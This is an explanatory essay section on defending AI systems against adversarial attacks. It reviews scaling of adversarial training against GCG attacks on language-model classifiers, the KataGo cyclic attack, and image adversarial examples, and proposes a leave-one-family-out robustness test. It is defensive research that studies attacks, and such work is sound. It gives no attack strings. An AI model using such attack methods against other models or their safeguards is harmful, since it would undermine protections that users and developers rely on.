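### More compute, broader attacks or a different approach

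The strongest argument for more compute comes from tests that keep the attack the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers and estimates how much adversarial training each model size needs to bring the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack below 10%. The compute required grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute for adversarial training and ten times as much for its original training. If this trend continued, adversarial training would take up a smaller share of total compute as models grew.

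In the same analysis, no model of any size reached the 10% target when the inner attack used random tokens instead of GCG. The favourable trend also assumes a fixed attack, but real attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues found that the compute needed for attack rose more slowly than the compute needed for defence.

Tseng and colleagues see some hope in training against a broader range of attacks. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation in their experiments, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover everything that matters. The obstacle is finding the attacks, since the adversary's side used 18 times as much computation as KataGo's in the nine rounds of iterated training. Faster methods, such as attacks on the hidden layers, could make much larger collections practical.

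They also suggest two approaches that don't depend on collecting attacks in advance. A program could train against varied opponents instead of copies of itself, which might expose strategies like the cyclic attack automatically. Developers could also update a deployed program as attackers probe it. The team didn't test either idea.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples will persist until the images a network confidently assigns to a class fill about as few dimensions as natural images do. Even in the most robust networks they measured, those images filled far more dimensions than natural images do.

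These results don't show whether adversarial training is the wrong approach. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the number of dimensions, yet the number fell as robustness rose. More adversarial training might therefore continue the trend, or a method that targets the dimensions directly might achieve the same result with less computation. Nobody can tell which until someone builds such a method and tests it against strong attacks.

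A more direct test for broader attacks would be to train models against a growing number of attack families, always leaving one out, and measure how often attacks from that family succeed. A steady fall in the success rate would suggest that wider coverage can close the gap. If the rate stayed high, as it did when KataGo's developer added positions from each new attack, adding more families would be unlikely to solve the problem.
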